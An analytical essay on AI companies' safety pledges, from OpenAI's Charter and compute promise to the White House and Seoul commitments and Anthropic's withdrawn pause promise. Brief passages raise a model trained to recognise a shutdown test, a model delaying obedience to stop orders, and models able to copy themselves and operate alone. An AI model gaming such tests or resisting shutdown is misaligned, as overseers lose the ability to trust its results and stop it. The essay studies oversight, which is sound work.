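The OpenAI Charter contains a more demanding commitment. It is a statement of principles first published in April 2018, according to Willison (2026). OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

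OpenAI's promise to step aside and help a leading competitor addresses the race directly, because a leading developer that trusted the promise would have one less reason to hurry. The promise is unusual in that it requires almost nothing of OpenAI until the trigger arrives, and then requires it to give up almost everything. OpenAI has far more to give up now than it did in 2018. Ebrahim reports that investors valued it at more than $500 billion by early 2026, and they did not expect a company worth that much to spend its best years helping a competitor.

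The Charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is value-aligned, whether it is close to AGI, and whether its chance of success is better than even. Honest people could easily disagree about each of these. The leading developers also have strong reasons to hide their progress, so OpenAI might not know when the conditions had been met.

In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published five principles for the company. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) leaves out the promise to step aside. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is much weaker than the promise, since OpenAI could collaborate with a rival on safety and still compete with it. Euronews (2026) reported the omission and wrote in a heading that OpenAI would no longer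 step aside.

That heading goes further than Altman did. His post doesn't withdraw the promise or mention the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the clause intact. That same month, OpenAI's public policy agenda named the five principles, which don't include the promise, as the guide to how the company builds AI (OpenAI, 2026). Altman also committed to being transparent about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's operating principles change, and he could easily have begun by saying whether the 2018 promise still applied.

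The word AGI did have legal consequences in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, under which, for years, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison found that this clause appeared to end in April 2026, the day after Altman published his principles. Microsoft had money at stake and could go to court over the definition, so the two companies had to negotiate the clause away. Nobody outside OpenAI has a comparable claim under the Charter.

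### What research has found about mission statements

Researchers have studied for decades whether mission statements improve an organisation's performance, mostly its financial performance. *Does Mission Matter?* (Bart and Baetz, 1994) examined 136 large Canadian organisations and concluded that mission statements may be of little value by themselves. Later studies disagreed with one another, and some found small negative effects. *Looking for the value of mission statements* (Desmidt, Prinzie and Decramer, 2011), a meta-analysis of 20 years of this research, found a small positive relationship with financial performance. This need not mean that the statements helped, because well-run companies may be more likely to write them.

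The content of a mission statement may matter more than its existence. In *A (Blurry) Vision of the Future*, Carton, Murphy and Clark (2014) predicted that leaders' descriptions of an organisation's ultimate goal work best when they combine many vivid images of the future with few abstract values, such as integrity or excellence. They reasoned that people who picture the same result can coordinate their work towards it. Records from 151 hospitals supported the prediction, as did an experiment with 62 groups of people with full-time jobs. The hospital data alone could reflect other differences between the hospitals, but the experiment makes it more likely that the wording itself has some effect.

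Carton and colleagues also found that leaders tend to use too little imagery and too many values. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Carton gave two examples of good imagery, Bill Gates's "computer on every desk and in every home" and President Kennedy's call to land a man on the moon. He said a vague goal leaves employees with different ideas of what they are working towards.

Neither version of OpenAI's mission does well by this standard. The longer one contained many values ("safe", "responsibly", "evenly") and no images. The shorter one has fewer values but still does not describe what a world that benefits from AGI would look like. If Carton and colleagues are right, deleting "safely" did little harm to coordination because the word did not help engineers picture anything specific.

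For a mission statement to change conduct, employees also have to believe it. *Mission statements and performance in non-profit organisations* found a significant positive relationship between mission statements and performance, which was stronger or weaker depending on employees' commitment, particularly their emotional commitment. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015) found that the values companies advertise do not predict their performance, but employees' belief in their managers' integrity does. The direction of cause is uncertain here too, since employees of a thriving company may think better of its managers. Still, both findings suggest that a safety statement has more influence where staff have already seen managers act on it.

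All this research measures how well organisations perform, which seriously limits its relevance here. A mission that helps a developer perform better could make it faster without making it safer. A vivid picture of being first to build AGI, for example, would presumably coordinate a team very well.

### Wording that persuades and wording that binds

Take an invented sentence of a kind that many companies publish: "We are committed to developing advanced AI safely and responsibly." Following Carton's advice, a leader could turn it into a vivid goal:

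> A technician working alone at 3 a.m. tells our most powerful model to stop, and it stops before she has put down her coffee.

A lawyer who wanted to hold the company to the same idea would write something duller:

> We will not release a model until an outside laboratory has ordered it to stop in 1,000 trials and it has stopped within ten seconds every time. We will publish the results before release. If we release a model that has not passed, we will refund all customers' fees for that year.

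The picture of the technician is more useful to an engineer facing a case that nobody planned for. Suppose she is working on a feature that no rule mentions, which lets the model finish its current task before it obeys. She can see at once that the feature conflicts with the picture. Yet the company could release a model that takes an hour to stop and truthfully claim to be still working towards its goal.

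The longer version lets an outsider tell whether the company broke its word, because it specifies the test, the tester, the passing mark and the penalty. The refund also makes the promise costly to abandon. But the promise is narrow, since a model could pass every trial and still be dangerous for reasons unrelated to stopping. Even for stopping, 1,000 successes in a row show only, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.3%, or some 3,000 failures in a million orders. A company that cared only about the wording could also train its model to recognise the test.

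A developer that wants both coordination and credibility therefore needs both kinds of sentence, but documents often fall between them. The Charter's promise to step aside specifies an act and even a probability, but it doesn't assign anyone to judge compliance or set a penalty for breaking it. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power for safety research at least gave a figure that someone could check.

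On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which contains material of both kinds. Its most quoted line, reproduced in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, is that "we would rather never build superintelligence" (AI well beyond human ability) than build it in a way that gives up human control. The line expresses a strong preference, but a company that believed it was keeping control could build superintelligence without violating it.

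The essay's proposals come closer to a testable promise. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before their models passed each capability threshold. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and says it will publish its own progress on that measure. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what models are doing. To make the proposals binding, developers would have to agree on a figure for each threshold and on who decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI wants the standards to be shared so that a cautious developer is not at a disadvantage, so the proposal is closer to a conditional commitment than the Charter's promise was.

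### Giving someone the power to enforce a mission

A company can also try to protect its mission by changing who controls the company. Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* examines three arrangements that OpenAI and Anthropic have used for this purpose.

- **Control by outsiders.** Before the restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit parent had full control of the business. Anthropic gave extensive control to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose independent trustees have no financial stake in the company and influence it chiefly by choosing directors.
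- **Limits on profit.** OpenAI capped what investors and employees could earn, so that they would have less reason to put money before the public.
- **A different legal form.** Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of society. OpenAI Group has now taken the same form.

Weiss is sceptical of all three. He argues that formal control can mean little when someone else supplies the money, computing power or expertise that the company needs to survive. For example, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not have kept the company together without him. Weiss adds that outsiders may know too little about the technology to recognise a danger that the founders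 would see.

The profit caps were weak because they were so high. Ebrahim reports that Microsoft's share of the profits was capped at 100 times its initial $1 billion investment. The cap would therefore have made no difference until Microsoft had earned $100 billion. Weiss points out that large technology companies often invest for benefits other than a share of the profits, such as early access to new technology. He also argues that capped owners gain less from growth, so they have less reason to accept lower profits now for the sake of safety and a more valuable company later. But capped owners also have less to gain from a risky early release, which counts against his argument.

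Ebrahim notes that a public benefit corporation must publish an annual report on its benefits, but that its board decides how to weigh society's interests and what to report. Weiss thinks this corporate form adds little. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly say that it will pay off in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. The form is some help to directors who want to be careful, because it permits them to be, but it does not make other directors careful.

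Some legal scholars make a harsher criticism of the outsiders with control, whom they call self-appointed mission guardians. Investors put up the money, but people they did not choose decide how much profit to give up for the mission. These critics find only one earlier example, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where an independent board looked after the social mission while Unilever owned the company. The best-known clash began in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, and the sales continued. The critics say the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. The critics think the same risk explains why Anthropic included a "kill switch", which lets a large enough majority of investors remove its guardians.

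There is still a good case for guardians. Harm to investors is a poor measure of failure, because a guardian who never cost investors anything would be useless. Guardians can also consider the outsiders who would bear much of the harm from an AI accident. Ben & Jerry's is also only one case, and its situation was quite different. Its board was pursuing a contested political aim through one subsidiary of a much larger company, whereas an AI developer's guardians would mostly decide whether a product was safe enough to release. Unilever could get around the board by selling part of the business, so the episode could equally support giving guardians more power.

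OpenAI's restructuring provides some evidence on the guardians' side. Under the original plan, control would reportedly have passed from the nonprofit to the for-profit business. In April 2025 a group that included three Nobel laureates wrote an open letter, which Weiss discusses, asking the attorneys general to stop the plan. The final agreement left the Foundation with the right to appoint every member of OpenAI Group's board. It also gave a Foundation safety committee authority that could extend to halting a release, and required the company's board to consider only the mission, not money, on questions of safety and security. It is hard to know whether the letter brought about these terms. But the attorneys general had a say because OpenAI's assets belonged to a charity, and they would have had no similar authority over a mission statement on an ordinary company's website.

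Ebrahim says that the Foundation has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control, because it owns only 26% of the shares. This confuses ownership with control, since the Foundation appoints the whole board and so has far more power than a 26% shareholder normally would. His other objection is stronger. All but one of the board members serve on both boards, so the people who are supposed to oversee the company are largely the people who run it. He describes two alternatives, the health insurer Health Net, whose 1992 conversion from a nonprofit left a separate foundation with 80% of the equity and majority control, and *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, a public benefit corporation owned by a nonprofit institute. Neither had to raise tens of billions of dollars from outside investors, who would probably have demanded a larger share in return.

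## Public pledges of 2023 and 2024 and how much was delivered

In 2023 and 2024, AI companies promised governments that they would test their models, guard them against theft and publish safety plans. OpenAI also promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research. Researchers and journalists have since tried to find out how fully the companies kept these promises.

### The White House commitments of 2023

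In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

1. have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities and flaws (red-teaming);
2. share information about risks with governments and with each other;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could use to run it);
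4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
5. develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images;
6. report publicly what their models can and cannot do;
7. study risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their promises, and breaking one carried no penalty. To check for themselves, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. The promise to study risks to society, for example, became four indicators, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores. The whole team settled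 the rest.

A company earned a point only if its own published documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. A zero can therefore mean that the company did nothing, or that it did the work but didn't publish evidence of it. Only the sixth commitment obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in full and still scored badly.

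The average score was 53.3% according to the paper's results section and 52% according to the abstract that Wang and colleagues published in October 2025. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9%, but it could be no higher than 20.8% if, as the paper also reports, eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five got full marks. Companies may have scored low because they did not disclose their security measures, since a company with good security has a reason not to describe it. Some signatories also build few models of their own and have little to protect. But each of the three indicators on weight security was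 publicly met by at least one company, so some disclosure is possible. Anthropic, for example, mentioned a programme for detecting threats from its own staff.

The average score for marking AI-generated content was 92.2%, but many companies got these points because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%.

The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, and those that signed in September scored 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better. This seems likely, since the six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers. Inflection, which signed in July but did not belong to the forum, scored only 36.7%. Large developers would probably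 have tested their models and published some of the results anyway. The scores cannot show whether any company changed its behaviour because it signed.

Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 review in which *MIT Technology Review* questioned the first seven signatories and received answers from six. The findings were similar, with progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and on reports by outsiders. This makes it a little less likely that companies scored low only because they had not disclosed what they had done, though the journalists also had to rely on what companies chose to tell them.

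### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries, including China and the United Arab Emirates, made a much more demanding promise. Each would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks were intolerable. They also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, archived by AGORA). Before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, each company had to publish a safety framework showing how it would do this.

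Like any pause pledge, the promise not to deploy becomes expensive only when a model crosses a threshold, and each company chooses its own thresholds. The agreement also lets companies change their approach as the science develops, if they publicly explain why. This permission applies to the paragraph containing the promise not to deploy, so a company could arguably drop the promise without breaking the agreement.

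Publishing a framework is far easier than holding back a model, but many companies missed the deadline, which was the Paris summit. Four more companies had joined by then, bringing the number to 20. A month after the summit, seven of them had still published no framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a research organisation that evaluates AI models. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices, so neither was counted. The chipmaker Nvidia published its framework soon afterwards, bringing the total to twelve, the number given in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

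In December 2025 METR still listed twelve frameworks and the same six companies without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June 2026, found that Zhipu, since renamed Z.ai, still had no published framework, and recommended that Mistral publish a full one. Both companies were then almost 16 months late.

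The existing frameworks leave much unspecified. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise ("we will") scored higher than a vague one ("we may consider"). Anthropic's framework scored 34%, OpenAI's 33% and Cohere's 8%, and the median was 18%. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, but SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped G42 write its framework.

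The standard was deliberately high, and an industry this young could hardly have matched aviation. A fairer benchmark is a framework that combines the best existing provision from any AI company on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". If nobody can tell when a model has crossed a threshold, it is unclear when the company's promise not to deploy it applies. It is also often unclear who would decide to hold a model back. The Future of Life Institute could not identify a body inside Google DeepMind that could halt a release independently of executives. It urged OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling the company's own safety advisory group.

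Stelling and colleagues graded developers' documents, not whether developers followed them. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. An earlier draft of the framework had contained specific thresholds, and Grok 4's abilities in cyberattack tests exceeded them. The final version, published in August 2025, omitted those thresholds.

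The *AI Safety Index* contains the latest independent grades, from a panel of seven experts that assessed nine companies in July 2026. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The other five received a D or lower. The panel judged more than the text of each framework, so companies that had published no framework could still get a D-.

The Future of Life Institute found that companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The EU's code of practice also requires a framework. But the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Those pledges were the most expensive in the frameworks. The institute campaigns against large-scale risks from AI,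 and its panel's grades are matters of judgement, but anyone can check the changes to the pledges by comparing the old and new wording of the frameworks.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new research team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the effort four years and "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Compute is computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Chips used by the researchers would be unavailable for training new models or serving customers. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, as writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

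The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Leike and his co-leader, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, left the company. OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work, who said the team never got close to 20%. They said that it received much less in the company's quarterly budget and that managers routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. Five said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and Altman returned, and another said it had existed from the beginning. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

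In April 2026, Tech Brew reported a more precise figure from an investigation by *The New Yorker*, which put the team's share at around 1 to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Both investigations found that the team received only a small fraction of what OpenAI had pledged, though they may have relied on some of the same people.

In its defence, OpenAI could argue that other groups' work counts towards the 20%, because it had promised the compute to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI, not to one team, and had said that it expected many teams to contribute. Holmes's *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* reported that when OpenAI broke up Superalignment, it said that it had moved the researchers into its wider research division. Work on making ChatGPT safer would not count, because OpenAI had described the new effort as additional to that work. Only OpenAI has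 the records to show whether other teams made up the difference.

Even with those records, it would be hard to say whether OpenAI kept its pledge. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the last year. The South China Morning Post described it as a fifth of the computing power secured "over the next four years", which suggests a share of a growing supply.

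To see how much these readings differ, suppose that all the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 provide 100 units of compute in a year, and that its supply then doubles every year, reaching 800 units in the fourth year.

| Reading of the pledge | First year | Fourth year | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 supply, every year | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 supply, every year | 5 | 5 | 20 |
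| 2% of the 2023 supply for three years, then 14% | 2 | 14 | 20 |
| 20% of the growing supply, every year | 20 | 160 | 300 |

The largest total is 15 times the smallest. A team that received 2 units in the first year would have a strong complaint under three of the four readings and none under the other. The reported 1 to 2% therefore does not by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise, and the four-year period runs until July 2027.

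OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher first and then run it on vast amounts of compute, so leaving most of the compute until the end would have made some sense. But that plan does not explain why managers kept refusing requests from the team that was supposed to build the researcher, or why they disbanded the team after ten months.

In August 2024, Altman reaffirmed that OpenAI would devote at least 20% of its computing resources to safety measures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. This differed from the original pledge, which covered a share of only the computing resources OpenAI had secured by July 2023. A share of all its resources would be larger, but "safety measures" could include routine testing of ChatGPT, which the original wording excluded. OpenAI could have made either version checkable by promising a number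 of chip-hours each quarter for a defined kind of research and letting an auditor confirm it.

### Whether companies keep cheap promises more often

If companies mainly want to avoid expense, they should keep cheap promises more often than costly ones. The three sets of pledges roughly fit this pattern. Most of the Seoul signatories published a framework, but the leading developers have backed away from pausing, and OpenAI apparently gave its team very little of the promised compute. This is weak evidence, though, because the promises differ in many other ways.

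The White House indicators allow a better comparison because they all applied to the same 16 companies. The counts below come from Wang and colleagues, and the costs are rough judgements.

| What the company had to show | Likely cost | Companies that showed it |
|---|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | Low | 16 |
| It belongs to a forum for sharing information | Low | 16 |
| It states what its models should not be used for | Low | 15 |
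| It supports efforts to help citizens understand AI | Low | 0 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | Medium | 2 |
| Its red-teaming covers every risk listed in the commitments | High | 2 |
| Its trust and safety team has enough resources or authority | High | 2 |
| It has a programme to detect threats from its own staff | Medium to high | 1 |

Companies scored much higher overall on cheap promises, but cost cannot be the only reason. Reporting what a model can do also advertises it, and every company earned the point for sharing information by joining the same government-sponsored consortium. Helping citizens to understand AI would be cheap for companies of this size, yet none earned the point. Rewards for people who report flaws are also fairly cheap, but eight companies scored zero on them. A lack of public disclosure is a poor explanation for those zeros, because a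 reward attracts nobody unless the company advertises it. Most of the companies that needed to mark AI-generated images did so, although it takes real engineering work. Six of the eight sat on the steering committee of the coalition behind the main industry standard, so they had already invested in it.

The costly promises mostly concern what happens inside a company, where outsiders cannot see it, so scores based on public documents would favour the cheap promises even if companies had kept both kinds equally well. The Seoul deadline avoids this problem because anyone can see whether a framework exists. Eight of the 20 signatories never produced a framework of the kind they had agreed to publish, which shows that companies also break cheap promises. Writing a framework costs little, but Stelling and colleagues point out that detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, so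 having one may be more expensive than it looks.

Checking whether a company kept a promise is only part of holding the company to it. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) uses a standard account of accountability with three conditions: others can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand an explanation, and that body can impose consequences. He finds all three in American regulation of medical devices, where the regulator can order a recall, and considers voluntary commitments by AI laboratories the weakest design of the six arrangements he compares. The pledges of 2023 and 2024 support his view. Outsiders could observe the Seoul frameworks fairly well, the White House promises in part, and OpenAI's use of compute only through leaks, but no outside body could penalise a company for breaking any of these pledges.

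Kahn reported that at least six other safety researchers left OpenAI in the months around the team's collapse, and one of them said that he had lost trust in the company's leaders. Redwood Research has argued that valued employees can win real concessions by threatening to leave, which suggests that such losses should have protected the pledge. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough standing to win its share of the compute, but he had already lost that influence by then and never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement.

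## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul commitments. The company promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise, arguing that a developer that pauses alone may leave the world less safe. Anthropic had not yet reached the levels at which it expected compliance to become very difficult, so nobody knows whether it would have kept the promise.

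### The 2023 promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) covers catastrophes that a model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, which loosely follow the levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 1 is for models that obviously pose no such risk, like a chess program. Level 2, where Anthropic placed Claude 2, is for models with early signs of dangerous abilities that are still too unreliable to be much use. Level 3 is for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that show early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate alone. Anthropic left level 4 undefined but promised to define it before training a level 3 model.

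Each level had its own safeguards. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to make its security strong enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights. Before releasing one, it had to have experts attack the model and confirm that they could not get seriously dangerous help from it. If Anthropic became able to build a model before it could meet these requirements, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

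To know when to stop, Anthropic planned warning tests that a model would trigger before it became dangerous. For example, if the danger began at 600 units of effective compute, a measure of training that also counts improvements in method, Anthropic wanted the test to trigger at 100 units, a sixth of that. It promised to repeat the test each time effective compute grew fourfold, so a model that just avoided triggering it at 99 units would face it again at 396, still well short of 600. In practice, Anthropic could not predict abilities this precisely. It admitted in October 2024 that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin.

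If a model triggered a test before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to stop training and investigate. If it found that the test had been too conservative, it could continue after writing better tests and updating the policy. If the model really was close to the next level, training could not resume until the safeguards were in place. Customers would keep the models they already had during a pause. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause, while few other pledges of the period included any plan to cover their costs.

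Anthropic also wrote that the policy "can and likely will be amended over time". The board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company had to publish the change before acting on it. But the board did not need the trust's consent, and nobody outside the company could enforce the old wording. The penalty for withdrawing the promise was therefore mostly a loss of reputation and of employees' trust.

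Two passages in the 2023 policy dealt with competitors. One allowed a "substantial loosening" of the rules in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were building AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe, though Anthropic would consult governments first. In the other, a footnote, Anthropic said that if another company's model posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It would therefore not count rivals' models when it measured how much danger its own added, to avoid a race to the bottom.

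### From a promise to a set of conditions

The emergency clause soon became much wider. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace the change to the second version of the policy, from October 2024. From then on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The developer no longer had to be a rogue state, and catastrophe no longer had to be imminent. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards on these grounds, it would have had to press the US government to act.

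This clause was in a footnote. In May 2025, the opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic did put much of the policy into practice. In May 2025 it activated its level 3 safeguards, including programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says in its announcement of version 3.0 that the policy pushed it to develop these safeguards and that their cost was reasonable.

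Anthropic also changed some requirements as they began to constrain it. Anthropic (2026) records that it once finished its tests three days late, and that the next version of its policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The company said the shorter interval led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated level 3, it stopped requiring that level's security to protect against sophisticated insiders. Each change may have been sensible, but together they show how easily a company can change a promise when it also decides what the promise means.

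Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the general promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, the company will keep protections at least as strong as those of level 3. Security strong enough to resist theft by most state hackers is now only one of the recommendations to the industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

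Anthropic still names three situations in which it would delay a model, but they depend on its competitors. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
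| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained catastrophic risk | To delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these requires a delay when Anthropic is level with a careless competitor, which is when the pressure to cut corners is likely to be greatest. The second situation may also be rare. If each of five such competitors independently had an 80% chance of containing the risk, the chance that all five did would be about 33%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about safeguards that its rivals keep private, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies.

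Anthropic replaced the promise with two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for the company's safety work, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the dangers of Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it decided to proceed. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report. Anthropic must then also describe how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public.

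Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted important information. Williams and Freund point out that the company otherwise sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out. They still consider the reports a real advance, because no other frontier developer gives such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

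Anthropic has since revised the policy. Version 3.1, in April 2026, stated explicitly that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, keeps the argument against Anthropic pausing on its own almost word for word. It also adds a test for a highly capable model, which can be met if, for example, AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

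### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic argues that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. If one developer stopped to improve its safeguards, others would carry on, and those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. In terms of the earlier two-company example, Anthropic thinks it would be adopting alone a commitment that helps only if both companies adopt it. It said in February 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

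The premise about competitors is plausible. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, believes that some companies close behind the leaders would see a lone pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He doesn't name them, so outsiders can't check this. But rivals have sometimes followed Anthropic towards caution. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first one, though this shows only that they will copy a step that demands little of them.

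An experiment offers some evidence about how people react to a competitor's choices. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online to play companies developing a technology in pairs. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more, whatever the other player did:

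| Choices | Payoff to each player that round |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 1 |
| One Safe, one Unsafe | 0.6 to the Safe player, 2.4 to the Unsafe one |
| Both Unsafe | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. However, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, someone who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% risk.

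Under these rules, players have a strong temptation to choose Unsafe. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would each get 59 units, 9 from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would win the whole prize. At a maximum risk of 60%, that player's expected payoff would be about 103, and the other player would be left with 8.6.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. For players who were level and had just chosen Safe themselves, the odds of choosing Unsafe rose by an estimated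 80 to 90%.

The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, has weaker support. Among players who had just seen two Safe choices, the link between a player's position and next choice was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction.

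The experiment kept competition constant, so it can't show that competition made people less careful. Its players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a reckless AI developer could endanger everyone. Players couldn't pause either, since even the Safe choice moved them forward. If real developers do react to one another this way, though, it complicates Anthropic's argument. A company that drops its restrictions may encourage its rivals to drop theirs, and one that stays careful may influence them more than the premise allows.

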